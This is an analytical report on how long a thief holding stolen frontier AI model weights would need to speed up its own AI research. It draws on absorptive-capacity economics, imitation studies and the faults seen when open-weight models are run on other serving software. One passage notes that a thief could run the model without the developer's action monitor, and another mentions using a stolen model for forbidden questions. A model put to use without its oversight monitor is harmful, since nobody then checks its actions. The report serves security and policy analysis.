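# How quickly a thief could put a stolen AI research model to work

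## What a stolen research model comes with, and what stays behind

A trained large language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, is a very long list of numbers called the *model weights*. During training, a program adjusts these numbers a little at a time until the model predicts text and completes tasks well. The developer keeps them in a file that anyone with access can copy exactly. For leading models, the file is terabytes in size, according to RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how developers could protect it. The file is an obvious thing to steal because it holds the result of the developer's spending on chips, data and research.

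Some models now do part of the AI research at the companies that built them. A *research-automating model* can do a substantial share of that work, such as writing training code and running experiments. A thief could try to use a stolen one to develop their own next models, as China does in AI 2027, a forecasting scenario from April 2025. The *integration time* is the time between the thief obtaining the weights and the model measurably speeding up the thief's own AI research. Its length is uncertain because the developer runs the model inside a large environment of software, data and tests, almost none of which is in the weights file.

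### One experiment, from idea to result

Suppose a researcher at the developer suspects that its next model would be better at mathematical proofs if it were given hard problems earlier in training. She explains this to the current model in a few sentences and asks it to test the idea.

On its own, the model only turns text into more text. The *scaffolding*, often called a harness, is the program around it that supplies tools, instructions, memory and a loop for working through long tasks. When the model writes a command, the scaffolding runs it, returns the output and prompts the model for the next step. This loop can run for hours. Every step also depends on the *serving stack*, the software and hardware settings that load the weights and produce the model's output correctly and quickly.

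The model first searches the *internal codebase* for the code that decides the order of the problems. This codebase contains the developer's own programs, along with notes and records of earlier experiments. Perhaps a colleague tried something similar last spring, dropped it because the effect vanished in larger models, and never wrote that down. Such unwritten know-how is called *tacit knowledge*, and the model gets it only if somebody passes it on.

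Next the model edits the code and starts two small training runs, one with the new order and one without. The runs use the *training stack*, the software that trains models across many chips, schedules experiments and recovers from failures. Their examples come from the *data pipeline*, which collects, filters, generates and delivers training data. Since the idea concerns proofs, the runs also use *reinforcement-learning environments*, which are automatically scored tasks that a model learns from by trial and error.

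Both runs finish, and the new order scores two points higher, which might be luck. The *evaluation infrastructure* is the set of tests, graders and review procedures used to judge whether a model or a research result is any good. Here, it means repeating the runs from different random starting points to see if the gain persists. A person then reviews the code before it joins the codebase. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, this review has become the slow step at Anthropic because Claude produces more code than people can comfortably check.

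The proof experiment is invented, but real ones look similar. The Next Web also reports on a project that nine agents (an agent is a model running inside scaffolding) carried out from start to finish. They proposed hypotheses, ran the experiments and shared findings on a forum. The work took 800 hours and cost about $18,000. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that more than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. An online monitor checks every action before it takes effect. A thief could leave the monitor out, and so would not need the developer's full environment.

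### What the file holds

A thief with the file has everything the model learned in training, including skill at programming, knowledge of the research literature, and habits picked up in the developer's reinforcement-learning environments. The *architecture*, the structure the weights fit into, may be missing, but RAND notes that an attacker might infer it from how the weights are laid out. Access to the weights can also reveal some of the developer's innovations that went into them, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on protecting research know-how.

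The serving stack, scaffolding, codebase, training stack, data pipeline, evaluation infrastructure and people all stay behind. These are also much harder to take in one go than a file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a custom training pipeline that takes tens of thousands of lines of code, and of a training recipe spread across code, internal documents and its developers' knowledge. A stolen model can retain traces of training on a task without giving the thief the task, the scoring program or the machines that ran it.

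### How large is the prize?

The most direct public measure is the R&D Automation Index, a prototype Anthropic introduced in September 2026. It uses a scale by Epoch AI, a research group, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the model completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, and reached AL5 in none of it. Anthropic's own models rated the work using Slack messages and other internal records, so outsiders can't tell how generous the ratings were.

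Leading a quarter of the tasks doesn't imply any particular gain in speed. Through the summer, Anthropic publicly estimated the gain at less than a doubling. In its August risk report, quoted in Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the system card (the technical document that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, gave an estimate of at least 1.5x. Anthropic was therefore not claiming a sustained doubling of its pace from AI.

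Outside researchers soon produced a higher estimate. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. It considered a range of 1.3x to 3x possible, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The speedup was 1.9x on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

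These numbers are uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4x when models from other laboratories are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

The conflict with the system card may be smaller than it looks. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the rise, then AI alone took it to about 1.7, still short of a doubling. This is the simplest way to apply the 80%, and METR may have meant something subtler. However, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A fair guess is that research speeds up by between 1.5x and 2x for an organisation that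 has the model and everything around it.

How much of that would travel with the file? The index cannot answer this. Write L(M, E) for the share of research that model M leads in environment E. Anthropic has reported two values:

- L(February model, February environment) is under 1%.
- L(August model, August environment) is 26%.

Both the model and the environment changed between February and August. Separating their effects would require running the August model in the February environment, or the February model in the August environment, and the index includes neither combination. A thief cares about a different quantity, L(August model, thief's environment).

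In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff with access to the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be unaided, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. A company's codebase and training software probably don't improve that much in a few months, so the new model looks like the main cause of the increase. But METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, Infobae reports, because staff put little effort into their answers and because an individual's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's.

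Anthropic's redactions suggest that something valuable lies outside the weights. The company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, as writing that explaining what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". That worry would be odd if a competitor needed only a copy of the model. But McCandlish also called the material commercially sensitive, and Anthropic was weeks away from a planned stock-market listing, so this evidence shouldn't be given too much weight.

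### Capability on the first day, speed-up later

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a leading model's weights give an adversary "immediate, deployable capability": the adversary can run the model, train it further and extract value with no additional investment in research and development. The earlier RAND report supports this, listing only the architecture and the computing power to run the model as prerequisites. It put the cost of running one at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. That estimate is from 2024 and concerns older models, but it illustrates how little running a model costs compared with creating it.

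For many purposes, such as answering forbidden questions or writing ordinary programs, a thief seems to need little beyond a working copy of the model and some public tools.

The opposing view is that a capable model and faster research are different things, because the speed of research depends on the whole organisation. Amdahl's law makes this precise, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic says it has run into the law in its own work. If a model speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s* and leaves the rest alone, the whole goes faster by

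1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

A model that does its part of the research 12 times faster speeds up an organisation by about 1.8x if it can handle half of the work there. If the same model can handle only a fifth of the work elsewhere, because the experiments need tools it can't operate or data nobody has prepared, the speed-up is about 1.2x. These shares are illustrative, but they show how a thief with a perfect copy of the weights could gain much less from the model than its developer did.

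RAND's own analysis partly supports this view. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count scaffolding among the "algorithmic insights" that they treat separately from weights. They argue that the value of a stolen insight depends heavily on the recipient's computing power, data and engineering talent, so they think the threat varies more for insights than for weights. But if stolen weights are used for AI research, their value should depend on the recipient in much the same way, because the model's work would rely on those same resources. Economists call an organisation's ability to recognise, assimilate and apply outside knowledge its *absorptive capacity*.

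Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides are timing different things. RAND's claim is about when the model first produces useful output, whereas integration time lasts until the thief's own research is measurably faster. A speedup can be hard to measure. METR had 11 weeks and a great deal of internal data, and still could not narrow its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration beyond a range of 1.3x to 3x, so a thief whose research went 10% faster might not be able to tell.

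### Rebuilding, connecting, and three kinds of thief

A thief can supply the missing environment by *rebuilding* or by *connecting*. Rebuilding means recreating the developer's scaffolding, training stack, data and tests. Connecting means running the stolen model in an environment that the thief already uses for its own AI research. Connecting still takes some work, because the model learned its habits using the developer's tools, but it should take far less than rebuilding.

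Which route is open depends on the thief. RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and skill in offensive cyber operations, which says how likely they are to get the file. What they can do with it afterwards is a separate matter, and three types cover most of the range:

| On the day of the theft | Established AI laboratory | State programme without a frontier laboratory | Small criminal group |
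|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Many, already in use for AI | Many | A few, probably rented |
| Serving stack | Its own | Public software, with engineers to adapt it | Public software |
| Scaffolding | Its own | Public tools | Public tools |
| Codebase and training stack | Its own | Public software and some in-house code | None |
| Data pipeline | Its own | Basic | None |
| Evaluation infrastructure | Its own, with experienced reviewers | Public tests, few reviewers | Public tests |
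| AI research to speed up | Yes, at or near the frontier | Some, well behind it | None |
| Main task | Connecting | Rebuilding | Using or selling the model |

The entries in the table are assumptions, and real thieves will not match any column exactly. A state could also give the stolen model to a laboratory on its territory, in which case the laboratory's column would apply.

The established laboratory should be the fastest but may have the least to gain, because it probably has its own research model and would benefit only from the difference between the two. A state programme could eventually gain more but would wait longer for it. Integration time barely applies to the criminal group, which has no AI research for the model to speed up. Its most consequential option is probably to sell the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a poorly equipped adversary might pass stolen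 insights to a better-resourced one. The same applies to weights, and the buyer would then need its own time to integrate them.

### The public record of stolen weights

Few cases are publicly known. In 2024 RAND counted at least one, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The count relies on news reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. Both leaks predate models that did a substantial share of AI research, so neither shows how long a thief would need to get research out of such a model. The count is also more than two years old and would not include thefts that stayed secret.

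Evidence on integration time is therefore indirect. Some comes from organisations that run openly released models on their own machines, and some from industries where one firm copied another's technology and then had to make it work.

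## Absorptive capacity: why a copied technology is worth more to some than to others

A thief with a perfect copy of a research-automating model may not soon get as much out of it as the developer does. An older view implies that the thief would, because research is expensive but the information it produces costs almost nothing to pass on. Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, trace this view to papers that Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow wrote around 1960.

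*Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) argues that knowledge can be easy to obtain and still hard to use, because what a firm can do with outside knowledge depends mostly on what it already knows about the subject. In the paper's example, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP, partly because they already understood various programming concepts. A firm that does its own research has the same kind of head start when it obtains a competitor's technology.

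### The model, with numbers

In *Innovation and Learning*, a paper from 1989, Cohen and Levinthal write a firm's stock of technical knowledge, *z*, as

*z* = *M* + γ(θ*S* + *T*).

*M* is the firm's own research and *S* is its rivals' research. A share θ of the rivals' research leaks, for instance through publications, departing staff or products that others take apart. *T* is public knowledge from outside the industry, such as work by universities and government laboratories. The firm's absorptive capacity, γ, is the fraction of this leaked and public knowledge that it can use, between 0 and 1.

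Since γ grows with *M*, a firm's research both produces new knowledge and lets the firm use more of everybody else's. In this model, leaks can encourage research, because a firm needs its own research to use what leaks from others. They can also discourage it, as economists had assumed, because a firm earns less from work that its rivals can copy. Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, regard the encouraging effect as the paper's critical insight.

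Suppose that two copiers each receive the same 100 units of outside knowledge. The first has a γ of 0.1 and can use 10 units. The second has a γ of 0.7 and can use 70. Cohen and Levinthal leave the exact formula for γ open, but a simple one shows where such a gap could come from:

γ = *M* / (*M* + β),

where β stands for how hard the knowledge is to learn. If β is 90, a copier with 10 units of its own research has a γ of 0.1, and a copier with 210 units has a γ of 0.7. Their total stocks of knowledge are then 20 and 280. The gap between them depends heavily on β:

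| Difficulty (β) | Units the small copier can use | Units the large copier can use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 50 | 95 | 1.9 |
| 90 | 10 | 70 | 7 |
| 900 | 1.1 | 19 | 17 |

The top row is a case Cohen and Levinthal mention, in which anyone can use the knowledge without special expertise, so a firm's own research makes no difference to how much it absorbs. In the rows further down, the same copied technology is worth far more to a copier that already knows a lot than to one that knows little.

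According to Cohen and Levinthal, knowledge is harder to learn when it is complex, when nobody has written it down, when it builds on earlier findings in the field, and when its producer didn't have the recipient's needs in mind. Keeping up with a fast-moving field also takes more research staff. AI research at a leading developer seems to have all of these features. It is less clear whether a file of weights has them, and much of the disagreement about how long integration would take depends on the answer.

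Leahy and Neary criticise the model for making γ depend only on the firm's own research and not on how much there is to absorb. This implies that a firm would use the same fraction of outside knowledge however much of it there was. A theft delivers a great deal at once, so the model may overestimate how much of it the thief could use. They also criticise Cohen and Levinthal's assumption that the harder the knowledge, the more an extra unit of research adds to absorptive capacity. This can't always hold, they point out, because extra research doesn't help with knowledge that is impossible to absorb. In their version, the benefit of extra research rises with difficulty at first and then falls.

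The simple formula behaves as they expect. For the small copier, one more unit of its own research adds about 3.4 units to *z* when β is 10, 1.9 when β is 90, and 1.1 when β is 900. An organisation that starts far behind would therefore gain little from a modest investment in learning very difficult knowledge.

### How well the evidence supports it

Cohen and Levinthal tested the theory on spending data from 1975 to 1977, covering 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturing firms. They combined these data with a survey in which research managers rated how relevant different sciences were to their industry. If absorptive capacity matters, firms should spend more on research when useful outside knowledge is hard to learn. Cohen and Levinthal assumed that basic science is harder for a firm to use than applied science, because university physicists, for example, don't choose their problems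 with the firm in mind.

The prediction held up fairly well. Firms spent more on research where basic science was more relevant to their industry, and slightly less where applied science was (coefficients of 0.189 and −0.080, a statistically significant difference). The exception was computer science, which counted as an applied field but had an effect on spending similar to that of some basic sciences, perhaps because it was advancing so quickly.

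This evidence suggests that firms set their budgets as if absorptive capacity matters, but the study did not measure how quickly any firm put outside knowledge to use, and it had no direct measure of how hard the knowledge was to learn. Leahy and Neary cite some later work that comes closer. Blomström and Kokko found that local firms gained most from the presence of foreign-owned firms when the technological gap between them was smallest, and Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen confirmed the importance of absorptive capacity with data on industries in 13 countries. None of these studies shows how many months a thief would need, but they make it hard to believe that all recipients of a technology benefit equally.

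### Why a thief can't simply buy it

Cohen and Levinthal doubt that an organisation can quickly hire the absorptive capacity it lacks. New staff can bring knowledge of the field, but they also need to know the organisation's routines, what it needs and who can solve which problem. Much of this knowledge is tacit, and people acquire it only by working there. Cohen and Levinthal cite research by Lee and Allen, who found considerable delays before new technical staff became fully integrated, especially in product and process development. A well-funded state programme that hired 50 experienced AI researchers on the day of the theft would still have to wait for them to learn its systems or, if those systems were inadequate, to build better ones.

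Secrecy could slow the thief further. When outside knowledge is unfamiliar, organisations often rely on a few *gatekeepers*, who follow developments elsewhere and translate them for their colleagues. Cohen and Levinthal warn that this isn't enough if the colleagues lack the background to use the translation. They also think it works badly in fast-changing fields, where it is better to expose many people to a new idea because nobody can tell in advance which part of the organisation will have a use for it. But a thief who wants to hide the theft has good reason to keep the stolen model in a small, isolated unit. Potential users elsewhere in the organisation would then never find out what the model could do for them.

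Researchers at an established laboratory may instead resist a stolen model because they prefer the model and tools they built. A group whose members share the same specialised knowledge communicates well internally but can become closed to outside ideas, the "not invented here" syndrome. Van den Bosch, van Wijk and Volberda (2003), in a review also titled *Absorptive Capacity*, report a related finding by Stock and colleagues from the computer modem industry. Firms that spent a larger share of their revenue on research were better at developing new products up to a point, beyond which performance declined. Such resistance is probably a smaller obstacle than having no tools at all, and a laboratory's managers can order people to try a better model.

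Cohen and Levinthal call the other extreme *lockout*. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field loses the ability to judge new developments, so it doesn't see why it should invest again. Meanwhile, the cost of catching up grows. The firm may never be able to use new knowledge in the field, however valuable that knowledge becomes. A theft could break part of this cycle, because a working copy of a leading model would be very clear evidence of the technology's value, but it would not lower the cost of building everything else.

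Being behind has one advantage, which is that there is more to gain. Aghion and Jaravel describe a growth model in which countries advance partly by inventing and partly by imitating the leaders. Imitation contributes

λ(1/*a* − 1)

to a country's growth rate, where *a* is its productivity as a fraction of the frontier's and λ is the intensity of its imitation. At 90% of the frontier, the term in brackets is about 0.11. At 25% it is 3, so with the same λ the laggard would gain 27 times as much.

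But λ is unlikely to be the same. In a version by Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes that Aghion and Jaravel discuss, a country further behind needs more skilled workers to catch up, so it may innovate less often and fall further behind. Similarly, an established laboratory would be quick to use a stolen model but might gain little from it, while a state programme would be slower but have more to gain. The theory doesn't settle whether the larger potential gain outweighs the slower uptake.

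### Four stages, and the assets around them

*Absorptive Capacity: A Review, Reconceptualization, and Extension* (Zahra and George, 2002) splits the process of absorbing outside knowledge into four stages. An organisation acquires the knowledge, assimilates it (works out what it means), transforms it by combining it with what it already has, and exploits it in its products or operations. The first two stages give a firm *potential* absorptive capacity and the last two give it *realised* capacity. A firm can be good at one and bad at the other. For example, it might collect its competitors' patents but never make anything from them.

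For stolen weights, the stages look roughly like this:

| Stage | Ordinary copier | Thief with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire | Obtain products, patents, publications or staff | Done once the file is copied |
| Assimilate | Work out how the technology functions | Run the model correctly and learn what it is good at |
| Transform | Combine the technology with existing products and methods | Connect the model to the thief's code, data and tests |
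| Exploit | Sell a product or cut costs | Do AI research measurably faster |

Todorova and Durisin (2007) dispute the order in *Absorptive Capacity: Valuing a Reconceptualization*, arguing that transformation is an alternative to assimilation. A firm assimilates new knowledge that fits the way it already thinks and works, but has to change itself to use knowledge that doesn't fit. On this view, an established laboratory could use the stolen model with tools that already suit such models, and might skip most of the transformation stage. A state programme without such tools would have to reorganise its research first. This seems to describe the two thieves better than a fixed sequence does.

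How well the knowledge fits depends on the source as well as the recipient. In 1998 Lane and Lubatkin introduced *relative absorptive capacity*, a firm's ability to learn from one particular other firm. Van den Bosch and colleagues explain that it depends on three similarities between the "student" and the "teacher":

- what they know, though each should also have specialised knowledge that the other lacks;
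- how they organise and reward their work, which serves as a stand-in for how they process knowledge;
- their dominant logic, meaning their shared view of which commercial uses of knowledge are worth pursuing.

A rival AI laboratory resembles the developer in all of these ways. It trains similar models with similar methods, and its researchers want similar things from them. A military research institute with the same number of chips might differ from the developer in every way listed. Lane and Lubatkin were writing about cooperating partners, whereas a thief can't ask the developer questions. Similarity probably matters even more for a thief, who has to guess the answers, because a similar organisation will guess better.

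Besides learning, a lack of *complementary assets* can be an obstacle. The economist David Teece pointed out in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) that an invention needs these assets before it yields its value. One of his cases is the CT scanner, which the British company EMI introduced in the early 1970s. Hospitals needed training and reliable servicing, and competitors such as General Electric were better placed to provide them. EMI lost its lead in the American market within about six years and left the business soon afterwards.

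This example should worry developers, since the copier did better than the inventor. A thief with far more chips than the developer could in principle gain more from the model. But much depends on which kind of asset the thief lacks. Teece separates generic assets, which a firm can buy or rent without tailoring them to the invention, from specialised assets, which depend on the invention or which the invention depends on. He calls assets *cospecialised* when the dependence runs both ways. Rented chips and public software are mostly generic. Tests that match a laboratory's own research questions are specialised, and a model and the scaffolding its developer trained it to use come close to being cospecialised. A thief with enough money can get the generic assets in days or weeks. The others take longer because somebody has to build or adapt them.

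### Why an almost correct copy can work badly

The cospecialised parts raise a further difficulty. In *Imitation of Complex Strategies* (2000), Jan Rivkin asked why competitors fail to copy successful firms whose methods are in plain view. He used a type of simulation from evolutionary biology in which a firm makes *N* yes-or-no decisions, and the payoff from each depends on that decision and *K* others. Imitators then try to copy the leader's choices or improve their own step by step.

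When *K* is zero, a firm that gets one of ten decisions wrong loses only part of the payoff from that decision. When *K* is four, each payoff also depends on four other decisions. A single mistake then changes about five of the ten payoffs and, on average, wipes out roughly half of the leader's advantage over a firm that decided at random. If every payoff depends on all ten decisions, one mistake changes all ten payoffs, so a copy that is 90% correct does about as well as random choice.

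An imitator can't rely on step-by-step improvement either. In a system with many interactions, it tends to stop at an arrangement that no single change would improve, even though much better ones exist. Reaching one of those would require changing several things together, and the number of combinations grows too quickly to try them all. Just 30 yes-or-no decisions produce more than a billion combinations.

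A thief with an exact copy of the weights avoids this problem for the model itself. A large model has vast numbers of interacting weights, and nobody could reconstruct them approximately from a description and expect the result to work. The problem can still arise when the thief runs the model with software, tools and data that may differ from the developer's. A thief who recreated 90% of the developer's environment might get much less than 90% of the benefit.

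Rivkin's result applies only in part here, for two reasons. Software engineers can test parts of a system separately, so they can often find a faulty connection without searching through every combination. And a thief who connects the model to an environment that already works isn't trying to reproduce the developer's system. The result therefore applies mainly to rebuilding that system, and applies to connecting the model to an existing environment only to the extent that the model depends on quirks of the tools it was trained with.

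### Slower before it gets faster

Even an organisation that does everything right may slow down at first. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which are useful across much of the economy. A firm that adopts one also has to train people, redesign its processes and write new software. Official statistics include the cost of this work but largely omit the assets it creates, so productivity at first looks lower than it is. Later, the firm benefits from the omitted assets and productivity looks higher than it is. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

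After adjusting for the hidden investments that went with computer hardware and software, the three economists estimated that the level of American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official figure.

Their curve mostly reflects mismeasurement, whereas a thief's dip would be a real loss of research. Suppose a laboratory moves a fifth of its researchers onto integration for three months, and its research slows by a fifth, so that it loses 0.6 months' worth of work. If the stolen model then makes its research 25% faster than before the theft, the laboratory needs another 2.4 months to make up the loss. It therefore breaks even nearly five and a half months after integration begins. A sponsor who looked at results after two months would conclude that the stolen model was useless.

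### What transfers and imitation have cost

Three older studies measure how hard it is to move technology between or within organisations. None concerns AI, but each covers part of what a thief would have to do.

In *Technology Transfer by Multinational Firms*, Teece (1977) examined 26 projects in which companies set up a technology in another country. Seventeen were in chemicals and petroleum refining and nine in machinery. He counted the cost of passing on and absorbing the know-how, including engineering, consultation, training and debugging the new plant, but not the equipment. These costs averaged 19% of a project's total cost, ranging from 2% to 59%. Transfers tended to be cheaper when the companies understood the technology well and had set it up before.

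These recipients had the owner's full cooperation, including engineers from the source company who could explain the design and help when something broke. A thief gets no such help, so the same work would presumably cost more. The cost also varies widely by technology. Some technologies arrive almost ready to use, while others need more spending on know-how than on everything else combined.

Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981), in *Imitation Costs and Patents*, studied unwelcome copying, which is closer to theft. They used data from firms on 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as developing it originally and took about 70% as long. The costs again varied widely. In about half of the cases, imitation cost less than 40% or more than 90% as much as the original innovation, and in roughly one in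 seven it cost at least as much.

The 70% ratio is a better guide to rebuilding the environment than to the model itself. Mansfield's imitators knew that a product was possible and could examine it, but they still had to develop their own version and prepare to manufacture it. A thief with the weights already has the finished model, so the ratio shouldn't be applied to it. The thief must still make its own environment, knowing roughly what the developer has. If a developer needed two years to build its environment, 70% of that would be about 17 months. Public software and the stolen model's help with programming could each shorten that a good deal.

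Szulanski (1996), in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, studied how one part of a company copies a successful practice from another, which ought to be easy. He surveyed people involved in 122 such transfers at eight companies. He found three barriers that mattered more than a lack of motivation, which managers often blame when transfers fail. They were the recipient's lack of absorptive capacity, uncertainty about why the practice worked, and a difficult relationship between the two units.

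The second barrier would be severe for a thief. Someone who sees that the developer's research has sped up can't tell how much of the gain comes from the model, the tests or the people, and so doesn't know what to build first. The thief's relationship with the source would also be extremely poor. However, Szulanski's data are questionnaire ratings, which show which problems accompanied difficult transfers but not how many weeks each problem added. People also had to learn the practices he studied, whereas much of what the thief wants is already in the file.

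### What changes when the technology is a file

In terms of the original equation, a theft sets the leaked share θ to 1 for everything the weights contain, because the thief acquires a complete and exact copy. Recognising the value of the weights is also easy, because developers publish their models' test scores. But the theft barely raises θ for the developer's other knowledge, including its code, its data and the tacit knowledge that has also proved hard to transfer in laser and weapons work.

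A stolen language model should be easier to assimilate than most technologies. Cohen and Levinthal expected innovations that come fully built into equipment, such as user-friendly computers, to spread faster than those that demand expertise from the user. A language model is an extreme case, because its user can ask for a program in ordinary English without knowing how the weights produce it. RAND describes stolen weights as an immediately deployable capability, which implies that β is close to zero.

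That is probably about right for everyday programming. It is more doubtful for AI research, which depends on so much outside the file. In the table of difficulties, the large copier can use about twice as much of the stolen knowledge as the small one if β is 10, and seven times as much if β is 90. People who disagree about whether every thief would benefit quickly, or only a few, may agree on the theory but disagree about how high β is for research.

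Unlike older technologies such as a chemical process, a stolen AI model can help the thief put it to use. It can read the thief's code, pick up unfamiliar tools from their documentation and write programs that connect them, and the thief can also train it further. In Cohen and Levinthal's account, absorptive capacity comes from the firm's own research, which it builds up slowly through its staff, whereas a stolen model itself adds to the thief's capacity to absorb it.

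The simple formula gives an idea of the possible effect. With β at 90, the small copier's 10 units of its own research let it use 10 of the 100 outside units. If the stolen model did the equivalent of another 90 units of research, γ would rise from 0.1 to 0.53, and the copier could use 53 units. Most of the large copier's advantage in absorptive capacity would disappear. Ninety units is a generous assumption, because a model can't do that much useful research in an organisation that lacks the chips to run experiments or the tests to check them. The organisation also can't give the model knowledge that nobody there has.

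The theory's ranking of thieves is therefore more reliable than any timetable taken from the older studies. An established laboratory should still benefit first, since it has more for the model to work with. Its lead over other thieves could be much shorter than it was for chemical plants or machinery, if they can get the model to do useful work early. A model that runs badly adds little to anyone's absorptive capacity, so the thief's first task is to make it run as well as it did for its developer.

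## Running the model correctly on other hardware and software

A stolen model can write fluent, sensible text and still be worse than the copy its developer runs. People running models they didn't train have often got plausible output within days or even hours. *Parity*, meaning output as good as the developer's, has taken longer, and it can be hard to tell whether a copy has reached it.

### What the serving stack has to get right

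A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are numbered pieces of text, usually a word or part of one. To extend a conversation, the serving stack converts it into tokens and runs them through the model's calculations, which give a probability for every token that could come next. The stack picks one, adds it to the conversation and repeats the process. Each part of the stack can fail in its own way:

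| Part | Its job | What a fault looks like from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture code | Carries out the model's calculations in the right order | Nonsense if the fault is large, slightly worse answers if it is small |
| Tokenizer | Converts text into tokens and back | Garbled text, stray markers, or weak answers from the first word |
| Message format | Marks who is speaking and where a request to use a tool begins | The model continues the user's message instead of answering, or its tools don't run |
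| Number precision | Sets how finely the chips round each number | Fluent text with more mistakes, often in long documents |
| Division across chips | Splits a model too large for one chip and combines the results | Errors that come and go, even with the same prompt |
| Sampling | Picks the next token from the probabilities | Repetition, odd characters, or answers that are too random |

Small faults in the architecture code are easy to miss. In February 2024 Google released Gemma, a family of *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone could download. In *Fixing All Gemma Bugs*, Daniel and Michael Han (2024) list eight faults they found in about a week, mostly in public software for running or retraining Gemma. One involved an *activation function*, a simple formula that the model applies between steps of its calculation. Google had trained Gemma with an approximate version of the formula,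 but some public software used the exact one. Han (2024) explains in *Fixing bugs in Gemma, Llama & Phi-3* that the exact version is wrong for those weights because training had fitted them to the approximation.

Another Gemma fault came from rounding. A model relies on each token's position in the text, but one program stored these positions too coarsely, so 8,190 and 8,191 both became 8,192. Near the end of a long document, the model could not properly distinguish the positions of neighbouring tokens. Short texts would have come out fine, so a quick trial would not have revealed the problem.

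A thief might also store the weights at lower precision on purpose, which is known as *quantisation*, so that the model fits on fewer chips. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight and 500 gigabytes at 4 bits. Quantisation does little harm if the developer trained the model for it, but otherwise it can reduce accuracy.

The developer's own files can contain tokenizer faults. Microsoft released its Phi-4 model with a faulty tokenizer definition and a small error in the message format. The programmer Simon Willison writes in *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth* that this explained the stray end-of-message markers he had seen in its replies. The Hans found that Gemma's predictions got worse without the special marker it needs at the start of every text.

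The message format caused the worst failure. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to run Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. In a test of about 4,000 requests, some of which called for a tool, the model made 1,286 valid tool calls on Moonshot's own service but only 218 on vLLM.

The main cause was a missing marker for the start of the model's reply. Without it, the model continued the conversation in plain text. vLLM also turned some empty messages into fragments of code, which confused the model, and discarded tool calls with labels that differed slightly from the expected form. After Moonshot and the vLLM engineer fixed the formatting, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007 according to the results table, or 971 according to the accompanying text. More than 300 calls were still invalid, some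 because the model called tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's service includes a separate program that prevents this, which vLLM lacked. A thief with only the weights would lack such programs too. The tool formats that a model learned in training also affect the scaffolding.

Sampling mistakes are easier to make and to fix. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot AI traces a significant portion of users' odd test scores to wrong sampling settings, such as the *temperature*, which controls how often the stack picks a less likely token. Moonshot then enforced the right settings on its own service.

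### Why a small loss matters in long tasks

Someone reading single answers might not notice that a model now makes a mistake in 3% of its steps instead of 1%. But AI research requires long chains of steps. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and a single failure ruins the task, then a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ:

| Steps in the task | 99% success per step | 97% success per step |
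|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 73.7% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 21.8% |
| 83 | 43.4% | 8.0% |

Over 50 steps, the slightly worse copy finishes barely a third as many tasks as the good one. Tasks of this length are realistic. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported in July that Kimi K3 took 83 turns per task on its AA-Briefcase test, up from 54 for Kimi K2.6. Moonshot says it tests tool calls so carefully because "tool errors compound in agents".

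The formula underestimates the chance of success because a model can detect and correct its mistakes. If it corrects two of every three, the chance of finishing 50 steps rises to about 85% for the good copy and 61% for the worse one. The gap is still large, and it could be wider if the serving fault also makes the model worse at detecting mistakes.

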